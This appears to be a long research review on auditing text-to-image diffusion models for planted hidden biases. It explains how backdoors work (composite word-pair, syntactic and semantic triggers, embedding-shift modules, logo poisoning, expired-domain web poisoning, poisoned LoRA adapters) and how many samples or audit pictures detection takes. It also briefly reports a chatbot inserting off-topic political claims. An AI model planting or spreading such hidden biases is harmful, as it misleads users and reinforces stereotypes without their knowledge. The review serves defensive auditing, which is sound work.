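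The effect on prompts with a trigger word was so obvious that any auditor who generated a few images of coffee would notice it. In automated captions of the burger pictures, mentions of McDonald's rose from 0 for the original model to 933 for the trigger-dependent Stable Diffusion 1.5. Mentions of Starbucks rose from 1 to 633, and mentions of Coca-Cola from 0 to 475.

General prompts were much less informative. Vice and colleagues wrote 369 prompts about people, objects and professions, only 2.4% of which contained a trigger word. They scored how evenly objects were distributed in the pictures, with lower scores indicating more bias. On prompts chosen to contain trigger words, the score fell in all four models as the planted bias grew stronger. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fell from 12.1 to 4.3 and then 3.7. On the general prompts, it went from 7.1 to 7.8 and back to 7.1. For another model,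 DeepFloyd-IF, it rose from 6.7 to 14.9 in the extreme version, which would make the heavily biased model look the fairest.

Vice and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trigger prompts and the original models' strong tendency to depict men. That explanation fits the trigger-dependent versions better than the extreme ones, whose brands appear without a trigger. A simpler explanation is that a single evenness score combines many skews, so a new skew can partly cancel an old one. For example, a model that draws more paper cups may draw fewer men, which makes the overall mix look more balanced.

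Two other scores, one for added or missing objects and one for pictures that a classifier couldn't match to the prompt, did rise on general prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of unmatched pictures went from 1.6% to 5.1% and then 29.2%. These scores work best when the steering adds things or makes pictures stop matching the prompt, so a change in a person's age or skin colour might barely affect either.

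The individual word counts were more useful than any of the scores. In captions for the general prompts, the trigger-dependent Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised mentions of "green" from 29 to 212 and of "cup" from 31 to 223, both of which fit Starbucks. The study made about 3,000 pictures per model version and prompt set on average, so only about 70 would have come from prompts with a trigger word. Even if all 70 showed a green cup, more than half of each rise would have to come from other prompts, which means the supposedly trigger-dependent bias had leaked into prompts without a trigger. An auditor with a reference model could look for such traces by listing the words whose counts changed most, without knowing in advance what to look for.

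### Triggers made of grammar or meaning

A trigger can be a sentence structure rather than a particular word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a backdoor in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. It sits in the text encoder and responds to a certain sequence of parts of speech, whatever words fill it. They chose structures that were rare in a large collection of real users' prompts, so ordinary users would seldom produce one by chance. An audit that only changes the words in one short sentence therefore tests just one structure.

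Zhang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured only 66.2% when they ran it for comparison. The two teams also measured different rates for BadT2I, 65.5% and 53.6%, although both found about 97% for the look-alike characters of Struppek and colleagues. Different test prompts and targets could explain the gaps, or one team may have set up a rival's method less carefully than its own. A published success rate applies to one set-up and shouldn't be used to estimate what an auditor will see.

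Chen and colleagues' own attack uses the meaning of a whole scene as the trigger, including its subject, action, object and place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The user can describe the scene in any words. Chen and colleagues changed only the weight matrices W_K and W_V in the cross-attention layers, which turn the text embedding c into keys, K = W_K c, and values, V = W_V c. After the change, descriptions of the scene produce nearly the same keys and values as the original model would compute for the attacker's prompt.

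This works for new wordings because the encoder gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. If two embeddings differ by at most δ, their values differ by at most δ‖W_V‖, where ‖W_V‖ measures the size of the value matrix. The keys have a corresponding bound. A change that redirects one wording therefore redirects its close paraphrases too. In the main test, the attacker's target appeared for all 100 new scene descriptions written by GPT-5. Across five combinations of scene and target, the average success rate was 99.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% for Stable Diffusion XL.

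The scene works like a composite trigger made of ideas instead of fixed words, and it leaks in a similar way. When Chen and colleagues trained the backdoor only on complete scenes, incomplete ones set it off in 78% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on XL. Adding incomplete scenes paired with normal images to the training data cut these rates to 3% and 6%. The remaining leakage depends on which part is missing, as the following percentages show.

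| What the prompt leaves out | SD 1.5 | SD XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| Action | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| Object | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Place | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Two of the four | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Three of the four | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures are a problem for any audit built around word pairs. A prompt that mentions only a cat and a butterfly contains two of the trigger's four parts, and the backdoor almost never fired with two parts missing. Three parts were sometimes enough, so an auditor needn't guess the scene exactly. But with 100 candidates for each part, there are four million triples, compared with 60,000 pairs. Testing every triple isn't realistic, so the auditor would have to choose scenes that matter to the model's users or that an attacker would have a reason to target.

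Embedding similarity gives auditors only a rough guide to which near-misses will set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that prompts less similar to the full scene generally set it off less often. But on Stable Diffusion XL, prompts without the action set it off about a third as often as prompts without the subject, even though they were slightly more similar to the full scene.

The near-perfect success rates apply to redirecting a scene to another prompt. They don't show that a scene could trigger a modest shift in, say, the age of the people shown. The mechanism doesn't seem to rule this out, since the attacker's prompt could be almost anything, but the bias rates and leakage for a small shift would need to be measured separately.

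### Steering without a trigger

Some planted biases affect every prompt. They aren't backdoors in the strict sense, because no trigger activates them.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, inserted a small module between the text encoder and the denoiser. It shifts the embedding of every prompt in a fixed direction, such as towards a gloomier mood. To find the direction, they had a language model write neutral captions and then rewrite each one to sound more negative by adding adjectives. If nᵢ is a neutral caption, bᵢ its negative version and E the encoder, the direction is the average difference over N pairs:

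d = (1/N) Σᵢ [E(bᵢ) − E(nᵢ)].

Each difference contains a change of mood mixed with details specific to that caption. Averaging mostly removes the details and keeps what the pairs have in common. Adding d to a new prompt's embedding makes the picture gloomier, but the same d is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others, so the module also includes a small network that adjusts the components of d to suit each prompt. The original weights of the encoder and the denoiser do not change.

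The bias can take different visible forms, such as a frown instead of a smile, a stiffer posture or a darker background. Huang, Jin and colleagues used LLaVA to compare pictures made before and after the attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1. It rated the altered picture as more negative in 80.2% of cases, against a baseline of 14.4%. The CLIP alignment score barely changed, at 0.3637 compared with 0.3633.

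Both percentages are shares of pairs, not shares of pictures that look negative. The 80.2% is the share of pairs in which the altered picture seemed gloomier than the original. The 14.4% comes from pairs of unaltered pictures, apparently the same picture twice, so it mainly reflects the judge's errors. Those errors can be large. On Stable Diffusion XL, LLaVA rated one of two identical pictures as more positive 46.9% of the time. Huang, Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to produce cheerful pictures, but that would affect both copies equally, so it doesn't explain why LLaVA rated one as more positive.

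The human results are more convincing. In a test, 24 people picked the altered picture as the more negative one 67.3% of the time, picked the original 8.9% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. When asked which picture was more likely to contain a planted bias, they chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, so the more negative mood didn't make them suspect tampering.

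The strength of the effect varies between models. For pictures of people from Stable Diffusion XL, the "more negative" rate rose only from 1.7% to 35.1%. On the newer FLUX-schnell, it rose from about 8% to 65%, but the "more positive" rate also rose, from 21.2% to 34.4%. Some of the change on FLUX-schnell may occur because two different pictures rarely look equal in mood. Huang, Jin and colleagues also show examples with cultural, religious and gender directions, but they measured only mood.

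They point out that a provider could switch the module on for chosen groups, for instance by IP address, and serve everyone else normal pictures, though they didn't test this on a live service. Such targeting would defeat an audit run from a single office, however many prompts the auditor tried, because the bias is triggered by the user's identity rather than the prompt. For an online service, the auditor should therefore send the same prompts from several accounts and countries and compare the bias rates.

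The module is easier to find in a downloaded model. Comparing the weight files with the originals would miss a module that came as separate code, so the auditor also has to read the code that connects the parts. It would also help to run the same prompt and seed through the suspect pipeline and a reference copy. An always-on module changes nearly every picture, so a few dozen pairs of pictures should be enough to reveal a difference.

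Training images alone can also plant a bias that needs no trigger. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) began *Silent Branding Attack* by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then put the toy into every picture they show, including one for "a cozy campfire scene". Unlike the planted features in B², the toy appeared with every kind of training caption, so the model learned to include it by default.

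Jang and colleagues then used the same effect to plant logos. They blended a logo into existing training images, left the captions unchanged, and fine-tuned models on the result. When every training image contained the logo, it appeared in 45.0% of pictures from a model trained on a general image set and in 39.7% from one trained on tarot cards. When a quarter of the images contained it, the rates were 10.5% and 14.3%. The CLIP score barely changed (0.313 versus 0.314 for a model trained on clean images).

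A trigger lets an attacker alter far fewer images. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, altering 5% of the images was enough for it to appear in 48.5% of pictures from backpack prompts. With the common phrase "4K, high quality" as the trigger, the rate was 45.5%. Without a trigger, the attacker had to alter all the images to get a similar rate. An attacker who controls only a small part of a dataset therefore has good reason to use one. Audits should also cover stock phrases, because many users add them to every prompt.

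Steering that affects every prompt is the easiest kind to sample. If 45% of pictures contain a logo, the chance that ten random pictures all lack it is about 0.3%. If only 10.5% contain it, that chance is 33%, and it takes 30 pictures to bring it below 4%. But somebody still has to notice the logo, which may be a small, unfamiliar emblem on a mug. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could pick out the repeated pattern when shown several training images at once. They give examples but no detection rate, so this promising check still needs measuring. It should also work on generated pictures.

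The logos can also spread to other models. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures generated by a poisoned one, it drew the logo too. An auditor who traces a model's training data should therefore check whether any of it came from another image generator.

### Prompt rewriting in commercial systems

Steering can also happen before the prompt reaches the image model. In many commercial systems, a language model expands, translates or otherwise rewrites the prompt. Users typically can't switch this off, and the web versions don't show them the rewritten prompt. This is a normal product feature, not an attack, but it belongs in an audit because it adds details that the user didn't request, and an auditor who sees only the final picture will attribute them to the image model.

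*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audits prompt rewriting in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, has 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. It consists of 280 English prompts for everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and a version of each for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian.

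Their first measure compares the rewritten prompts for the same subject with and without a place named. They convert both to vectors and take one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so a higher score means the place changed the text more. The United States had the lowest scores (0.21 to 0.31, depending on the system), and Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, 0.47. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland may well differ from the default. Language may also explain part of the gap, because the prompts for the United States were in English, like the baseline.

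A second measure combines how much of the vocabulary added by the rewriting is distinctive of one place with how many prompts receive those words. For the Swiss and Nordic versions that scored highest, the ten most distinctive words covered 77% to 96% of prompts. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared whether the subject was politics, advertising or family life. The rewriting added pyramids and pharaohs for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti for Mexico. All three systems showed similar patterns, which suggests a common source in their training rather than a decision by one company.

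To test whether the rewriting changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts from GPT-Image to two open models that don't rewrite prompts, keeping each model's settings the same. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. Kangaroos and the outback became typical in pictures of Australia only after rewriting, as did pubs and cobblestones in pictures of the United Kingdom. A longer prompt would probably make pictures more specific anyway, but length wouldn't explain why the additions were kangaroos and pubs.

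This evidence is strong but narrow, covering one company's rewriting and four English-speaking places, plus a smaller study of Switzerland with similar results. The image models also added stereotypes of their own. For India, they drew bindis and dhotis when given the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Across all the places, only 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures, depending on the system, were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts.

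The same distinction applies to other audits of commercial systems. For example, the stereotype score for GPT Image 2 in *IMPLICIT-Bench* measures the whole service, so it can't by itself show that the image model causes the stereotyping. Refusals can also distort the results. DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image blocked some prompts, disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian places, so the remaining images aren't a neutral sample.

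The rewriting layer could also be used for deliberate steering. An instruction to add a certain feature whenever two words occur together would act as a composite trigger without any change to the image model. Urman and colleagues found no sign of such instructions, but they weren't looking for them. Where a service returns the rewritten prompt, such an instruction would be unusually easy to detect because the added feature would appear in the text. All three systems in the audit return the rewritten prompt to software developers. Urman and colleagues had to drop a fourth system, from xAI, after the company withdrew that access.

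### Choosing what to test

An auditor with a downloaded model can compare weights, read the code and fix the seed. Someone auditing an online service can do none of this reliably, and has to depend on varied prompts, several accounts and any rewritten prompts that the service returns. The table lists where each form of steering occurs, what triggers it and a sensible first test for it.

| Source | Where the steering sits | What sets it off | What changes | First test |
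|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues (B²) | Model weights, through training data | Two ordinary words together | A feature the prompt left open | Word pairs, against a reference model |
| Struppek and colleagues | Text encoder | A look-alike character or a word | The whole picture, or one attribute | Encoder weights, against the public release |
| Zhai and colleagues | Denoiser | An invisible character, or a phrase at the start | A patch, an object or the style | Denoiser weights, against a trusted copy |
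| Vice and colleagues | Text encoder or denoiser | An everyday word, or nothing | Brands | Everyday nouns, with counts of unrequested objects |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text encoder | A sentence structure | The whole picture | The same content in varied sentence structures |
| Chen and colleagues | Cross-attention weights | The meaning of a whole scene | The whole scene | Complete scenes, then scenes with one part missing |
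| Huang, Jin and colleagues | A module after the text encoder | Nothing in the prompt, though a provider could choose the users | Mood | Pipeline code, or the same prompts from several accounts |
| Jang and colleagues | Model weights, through training images | Nothing, or a common word or phrase | Logos | Many pictures side by side |
| Urman and colleagues (not an attack) | Prompt rewriting before the image model | A named place | Stereotyped objects and settings | The rewritten prompt |

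## Who could plant a hidden bias, and how much it could matter

How much auditing a model needs depends on who could have tampered with it and how many images the tampering would change. Naseh and colleagues list four possible attackers: an insider with access to the training data, a company that biases its own model, someone who publishes an altered model for others to download, and someone who posts images online hoping a developer will collect them for training. The first three can be fairly sure that the model will be trained on their samples, but the fourth can't.

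### Insiders and providers

An insider needs to be able to add samples to the training or fine-tuning data, and to know what type of model the data is for so that they can test whether the bias works. They don't need access to the training run. The B² experiments match this situation well, but they don't show how easily someone could get into that position. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

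A provider controls the data, the weights, the code and the choice of users, so it faces no technical barrier to planting a bias. It also has little need for a composite trigger, because rewriting prompts is easier than retraining a model. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, built a prompt-rewriting system to reduce bias. GPT-4 checks whether a prompt about a person leaves out race or gender, and if so adds one at random before the prompt reaches Stable Diffusion XL. This drastically reduced the race and gender skews in the pictures. The same system would create a skew if it added a fixed value instead of a random one.

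Hidden instructions or training could also steer text chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts how the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. Whatever the cause, the claims were easy to spot because they had nothing to do with the topic. An unrequested feature in a picture of a doctor is harder to notice, so a similar change to an image generator could last much longer.

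### Shared models and adapters

To publish an altered model, an attacker needs only an account on a sharing site and something people want to download. The attacker trains the model privately, so they can measure the bias rate and the leakage and adjust the training until they are satisfied. LoRA adapters are convenient for this attack because users add them to a base model they already trust.

*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes an adapter that works as advertised but produces content the attacker chose when the prompt combines a common adjective with a harmless trigger word. This is close to a composite trigger, although the adapter produces predefined content instead of shifting details the prompt leaves unspecified. Training the adapter takes a small dataset and little computing power. According to the paper, the main sharing sites generally don't check adapters for backdoors.

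*Customization under Fire* describes a test of this on two such sites, Civitai and Liblib. The researchers uploaded poisoned adapters as private files that nobody else could use, and the sites' scanners failed to stop them. They reported the problem to both sites twice and deleted the files. In their tests, the planted behaviour also survived switching the base model and merging the adapter with others, both of which users commonly do. Because the uploads were private, we don't know how many people would have downloaded them, but this route has the most direct evidence of the four and requires no access to anyone else's systems.

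### Pictures planted on the web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a way to change pictures in existing public datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys one can supply new pictures, under the old captions, to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They also bought a few domains and logged the requests without supplying any pictures. The logs showed that people were still downloading LAION-400M at least ten times a month.

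However, an attacker who buys domains can't edit the captions, and B² needs many captions that contain both trigger words. LAION-400M has only 791 with both "doctor" and "reading". About 0.71% of its pictures were on expired domains, so if those 791 are typical, someone who bought every expired domain would control five or six of them. The fewest poisoned samples Naseh and colleagues tried was 50. The attacker would therefore need a much more common word pair, or would have to post new pictures with captions and wait for a developer to collect them. Neither team measured how many such pictures would end up in a dataset.

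It's also unclear whether a larger dataset makes poisoning less effective. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents this as a key finding about poisoning generative AI, but Souly and colleagues tested only language models.

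Composite triggers may need more poisoned samples than unusual strings do. An unusual string rarely appears in clean captions, so little of the clean data contradicts the poisoned samples. An ordinary word pair also appears in clean captions, and the number of poisoned samples needed may grow with the number of those captions. If so, the attacker faces a trade-off, because pairs that users type often are likely to be common in captions too. The B² dilution tests don't settle whether this happens.

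### Known cases

None of the research described so far reports a composite-trigger bias in a model in public use. In every example, researchers planted the bias themselves. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their domain method by searching for pictures that had changed after a domain changed owners. They found no such case in versions of LAION-400M up to August 2022. They found one in a smaller dataset, but the new owner was only showing advertisements.

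This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. About 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M had at least one changed picture, so Carlini and colleagues could inspect only a sample of a few thousand. They also couldn't have found new pictures posted with new captions, or anything an insider did.

Users are unlikely to report a composite trigger. Few type both trigger words, and those who do get pictures that suit their prompts. A lack of reports is better evidence against crude attacks, such as a logo on every cup of coffee, than against composite triggers, because many users would see the crude ones.

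### Whether skewed pictures change beliefs

Naseh and colleagues left the effect of hidden bias on users' beliefs to future work. The closest evidence comes from experiments with pictures whose skew was natural or chosen openly by the researchers.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 Americans to search Google. One group searched for pictures of occupations and another for news text about them, with 22 occupations per person, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. All participants rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Ignoring direction, these associations were on average 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in either of the others. This average effect is small, but some occupations showed a larger one. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text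 group and −0.62 in the picture group. The picture group also scored higher than the control group on a test of implicit bias three days later, though Guilbeault and colleagues treat their implicit-bias results as only suggestive.

The effect also occurs with generated pictures. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment with 100 people, who chose which of six faces of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. After viewing Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, participants chose a White man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is about seven percentage points. The experiment didn't test how long the shift lasted.

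AlDahoul and colleagues ran four survey experiments in which people viewed six generated pictures and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of American accountants who are men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw stereotyped sets gave more biased estimates on three of the four questions. Stereotyped sets had no significant effect on the remaining question, about the share of White people in a profession. People who saw varied sets gave less biased estimates on all four questions than those who saw no pictures.

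A B² model would probably produce smaller effects than these. Every picture in the stereotyped sets fitted the stereotype, whereas B² reached an average of 63% on varied prompts. AlDahoul and colleagues also had participants describe features such as each person's gender or skin tone, which drew their attention to what the study was testing.

Knowing that a picture is artificial doesn't reliably protect viewers. In experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, crediting a picture to an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference. But a picture meant to persuade can backfire if viewers suspect it is AI-generated, as *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* found.

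Skewed pictures can also harm people who never use the generator. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) had 570 Americans rate job applicants. Participants who had seen AI-generated faces selected for attractiveness rated the same real candidates less hireable and less trustworthy than other participants did, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

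All these experiments guaranteed that people saw the skewed pictures. A field experiment with text suggests how much that matters. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people a chatbot, and for eight weeks one group's version quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject never came up for 40% of the group. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations, so the hidden arguments were less persuasive even when they did come up.

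Unlike a private chat, a published picture can reach thousands of people who never typed the prompt. But a trigger made of a rare word pair would come up in prompts far less often than the economy does in conversation.

### Comparison with natural bias and open steering

The number of pictures a bias changes is roughly N × f × Δ, where N is the number of pictures, f is the share of prompts containing the relevant words, and Δ is the change in the bias rate. Of the 7 million Midjourney prompts in the B² study, three contained both "doctor" and "reading". The planted bias raised the rate by 62.6 percentage points, so at one picture per prompt it would change about two pictures.

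Natural bias affects far more pictures. The word "doctor" appeared in 12,482 of those prompts, and AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL drew a woman in 4.85% of its pictures of doctors. If the baseline is that half of doctors are women, that skew would change about 5,600 pictures, nearly 3,000 times as many. The figures come from different models and concern different features, but a gap that large would remain even if they were considerably wrong.

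Leakage complicates the comparison. Applying the single-word increases from the B² experiments to the same prompts gives about 2,200 changed pictures for "doctor" and 4,000 for "reading". These are high estimates, since many of the "reading" prompts may not produce a picture of a person and fine-tuning itself may explain part of the increase. Even so, a leaky composite trigger could change far more pictures through prompts with only one of its words than through prompts with both. A trigger with no leakage would be much harder to find, but it would also matter much less unless the model's users often type both words, as they might in a tool for making hospital leaflets.

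Recent models also still show natural bias. Alvero and colleagues tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026 with prompts that never mentioned looks. Of these, 23 had enough rated pictures to compare, and people rated the faces from all 23 as more attractive than photographs of real people. On both main automated measures, every generator's faces scored higher when the prompt specified White people than when it specified Black or Nigerian people. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025) found that DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 drew too many men in science and engineering jobs, even when German prompts named both the male and the female form of the job title.

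Open steering by a provider can affect just as many prompts, but because the provider discloses it, users can object or choose another service. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* suggests that even steering towards an equal gender balance could be unpopular where the real proportions are unequal.

An auditor with a small budget should therefore usually measure natural bias on common prompts first. But a planted bias can matter even if it affects few pictures, because it can target an election or a particular group, and finding one means somebody had access to the model and may have planted others. A search for composite triggers is most worthwhile when the model or an adapter comes from an unknown uploader, when nobody can account for the fine-tuning data, or when users' prompts are so similar that a particular word pair would come up often. It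 is less urgent for a general-purpose model whose weights match a trusted release.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's cybersecurity rules require providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use but not image generation, so most image generators fall outside this duty unless someone builds them into a high-risk system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, so an auditor should check which of them currently apply.

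A large image generator can also count as a general-purpose model under the Act, so its provider must publish a summary of the training data. The summary might show that a developer used scraped pictures, but it wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned samples. The Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes models have if they were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Most image generators are probably well below that.

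The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition covers poisoning and supply-chain attacks on generative AI, though it deals mostly with language models. It gives auditors a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary guidance and doesn't require anyone to test an image generator for hidden biases.

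## Why a standard output audit misses a composite trigger

Most bias audits of image generators examine only the outputs. The auditor writes a set of prompts, generates images, counts features the prompts did not specify, and compares the counts with a baseline. This works well for natural bias, which affects ordinary prompts, but poorly for composite triggers, mainly because the prompts almost never contain both trigger words. Even when they do, other parts of the procedure can cause the audit to miss the bias.

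### How auditors choose prompts and features

Early audits fixed their prompts and questions in advance. Stable Bias, by Luccioni and colleagues, used prompts of the form "Photo portrait of X", where X was an occupation from US labour statistics. DALL-Eval, by Cho, Zala and Bansal, checked gender and skin tone. Fixed lists make models easy to compare because every model gets the same ones.

Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, objected that the relevant biases differ from prompt to prompt. For any given prompt, their tool asks a language model which biases might occur and has it write variants that spell out the alternatives. If the prompt is "a doctor reading" and the possible bias is gender, the variants might specify a male and a female doctor. The tool generates 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each variant. A vision-language model then answers questions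 about the pictures, and the tool counts the concepts in its answers. The similarity between two sets of pictures is

CAS = Σ min(wᵢ, wᵢ′) / Σ max(wᵢ, wᵢ′),

where wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the frequencies of concept i in the two sets. If the original pictures resemble one variant much more than the others, the model has a strong default. TIBET measures this by the average distance of the similarity scores from their mean, rescaled so that 0 means equal similarity to every variant and 1 means similarity to only one.

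OpenBias starts from a set of captions instead. A language model proposes biases that each caption might reveal, the image model generates images from the captions, and a vision-language model answers questions about the images. *GradBias* (2024) presents OpenBias alongside a second method, which estimates how individual words in a prompt influence a bias. OpenBias and TIBET are both open-set bias detectors, so an auditor doesn't have to list the features beforehand but still has to supply the prompts.

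More recent audits are larger. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applied the three scores that Vice and colleagues had developed to models from the Hugging Face Hub, which hosted about 56,000 text-to-image models at the time. It found a trade-off between artistic style and measured bias, so an odd score may only mean that someone trained the model to draw in a particular style. The 2026 audits IMPLICIT-Bench and WORLDVIEW use thousands of prompts, but the prompts were chosen to bring out known stereotypes and differences between places.

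Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, went further by having software search for the prompts that produce the most biased pictures. For each prompt, a language model writes 15 variations that spell out different ways to read it, and the image model draws the original prompt 15 times. If Sᵢⱼ is the CLIP similarity between variation i and picture j, the bias score is

½ [Q(maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ) + Q(maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ)] / mean(S),

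where Q picks the fourth-lowest of 15 values. The first term is low when several variations have no matching picture, and the second is low when several pictures match no variation. A low score therefore indicates bias.

Cohen and colleagues checked the score against gender majorities in US occupations. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for Stable Bias and 0.64 for OpenBias. The score also agreed fairly well with people's judgments of which of two prompts gave less biased pictures (a correlation of 0.71 over 40 questions). These are good results for natural bias, but neither test included planted bias.

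### The prompts almost never contain both words

Naseh and colleagues found "doctor" and "reading" together in 791 of LAION-400M's 400 million captions. If an auditor's prompts contained both words at the same rate, an audit of 10,000 prompts would include the pair about 0.02 times on average (10,000 × 791 / 400,000,000), or about once every 50 audits. The table gives the same calculation for all the word pairs they counted.

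| Words | Captions with both | Expected hits in 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chinese" + "eating" | 1,873 | 0.05 | 640,000 |
| "president" + "writing" | 1,005 | 0.03 | 1.2 million |
| "doctor" + "reading" | 791 | 0.02 | 1.5 million |
| "Einstein" + "writing" | 88 | 0.002 | 14 million |
| "professor" + "cinematic" | 7 | 0.0002 | 170 million |

These figures assume that the prompts are independent random draws and resemble web captions. Real users' prompts may contain the trigger less often. For "doctor" and "reading", the three hits in 7 million Midjourney prompts mentioned earlier work out to 0.004 hits per 10,000 prompts. Prompts written by a language model could contain the trigger more often, since a model asked for everyday scenes might well describe a doctor reading a chart.

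A template audit cannot catch a trigger that combines "doctor" and "reading". The template "Photo portrait of a doctor" contains an occupation but no activity, so even with another thousand occupations, no prompt would contain both words. To cover pairs, an auditor has to write prompts that deliberately combine words.

### Averages dilute the effect

Even if an audit happens to include prompts with both trigger words, the average bias rate over all prompts rises by only f × Δ, where f is the share of prompts with both words and Δ is the rise in the bias rate on those prompts. For the doctor bias, Δ is 62.6 percentage points. One such prompt in 10,000 would raise the average by 0.006 points, which nobody would notice. To raise it by one point, 160 of the 10,000 prompts would have to contain both words.

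Averaging over smaller groups helps somewhat. If an audit has 100 prompts about doctors and five of them also mention reading, the average for doctors rises by 3.1 points. But with one picture per prompt, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about five points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Chinchure and colleagues warned that averaging across prompts can also mask natural biases, and *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) repeats the warning. Reporting each prompt or word pair separately removes the dilution, but the auditor then has to make a very large number of comparisons, each with enough pictures to be reliable.

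### How many pictures a search would need

For a known pair and a known feature, very few pictures are enough. Let p₁ and p₂ be the bias rates of the suspect model and the reference model, and p̄ their average. The standard approximation for the number of pictures needed from each model is

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z_α depends on how strict the test is, and z_β on its power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. With the doctor bias's rates of 80.8% and 18.2%, n is 9. The approximation is rough for such small samples, and Fisher's exact test, which avoids it, needs 12. With either sample size, an auditor who knew what to look for could test for the bias in minutes.

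An auditor who doesn't know the pair might try 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs and adjectives, or a million pairs. At the 5% level, about 50,000 harmless pairs would be flagged by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which raises z_α to 5.45 and n to 48. The search then takes 48 million pictures from the suspect model and as many from the reference model.

Naseh and colleagues say that enumerating all the combinations isn't feasible. That is probably true for most auditors, but only because of their budgets. If a machine makes one picture per second, 48 million pictures take about 18 months, or less than six days on a hundred machines. A developer with a large computing cluster could do this, though it would be expensive.

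Of the six biases in the B² experiments, the doctor bias is also the easiest to find from its word pair. The next table applies the same formula to all six, using the bias rates that Naseh and colleagues measured. The last column assumes that the auditor tests only the first word of the pair.

| Planted bias | Known pair | One of a million pairs | First word alone, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor | 9 | 48 | 98 |
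| Female professor | 10 | 50 | 17 |
| Bald president with a red tie | 13 | 65 | 180 |
| Einstein in a top hat | 18 | 93 | 474 |
| President with a yellow wall | 25 | 125 | about 25,000 |
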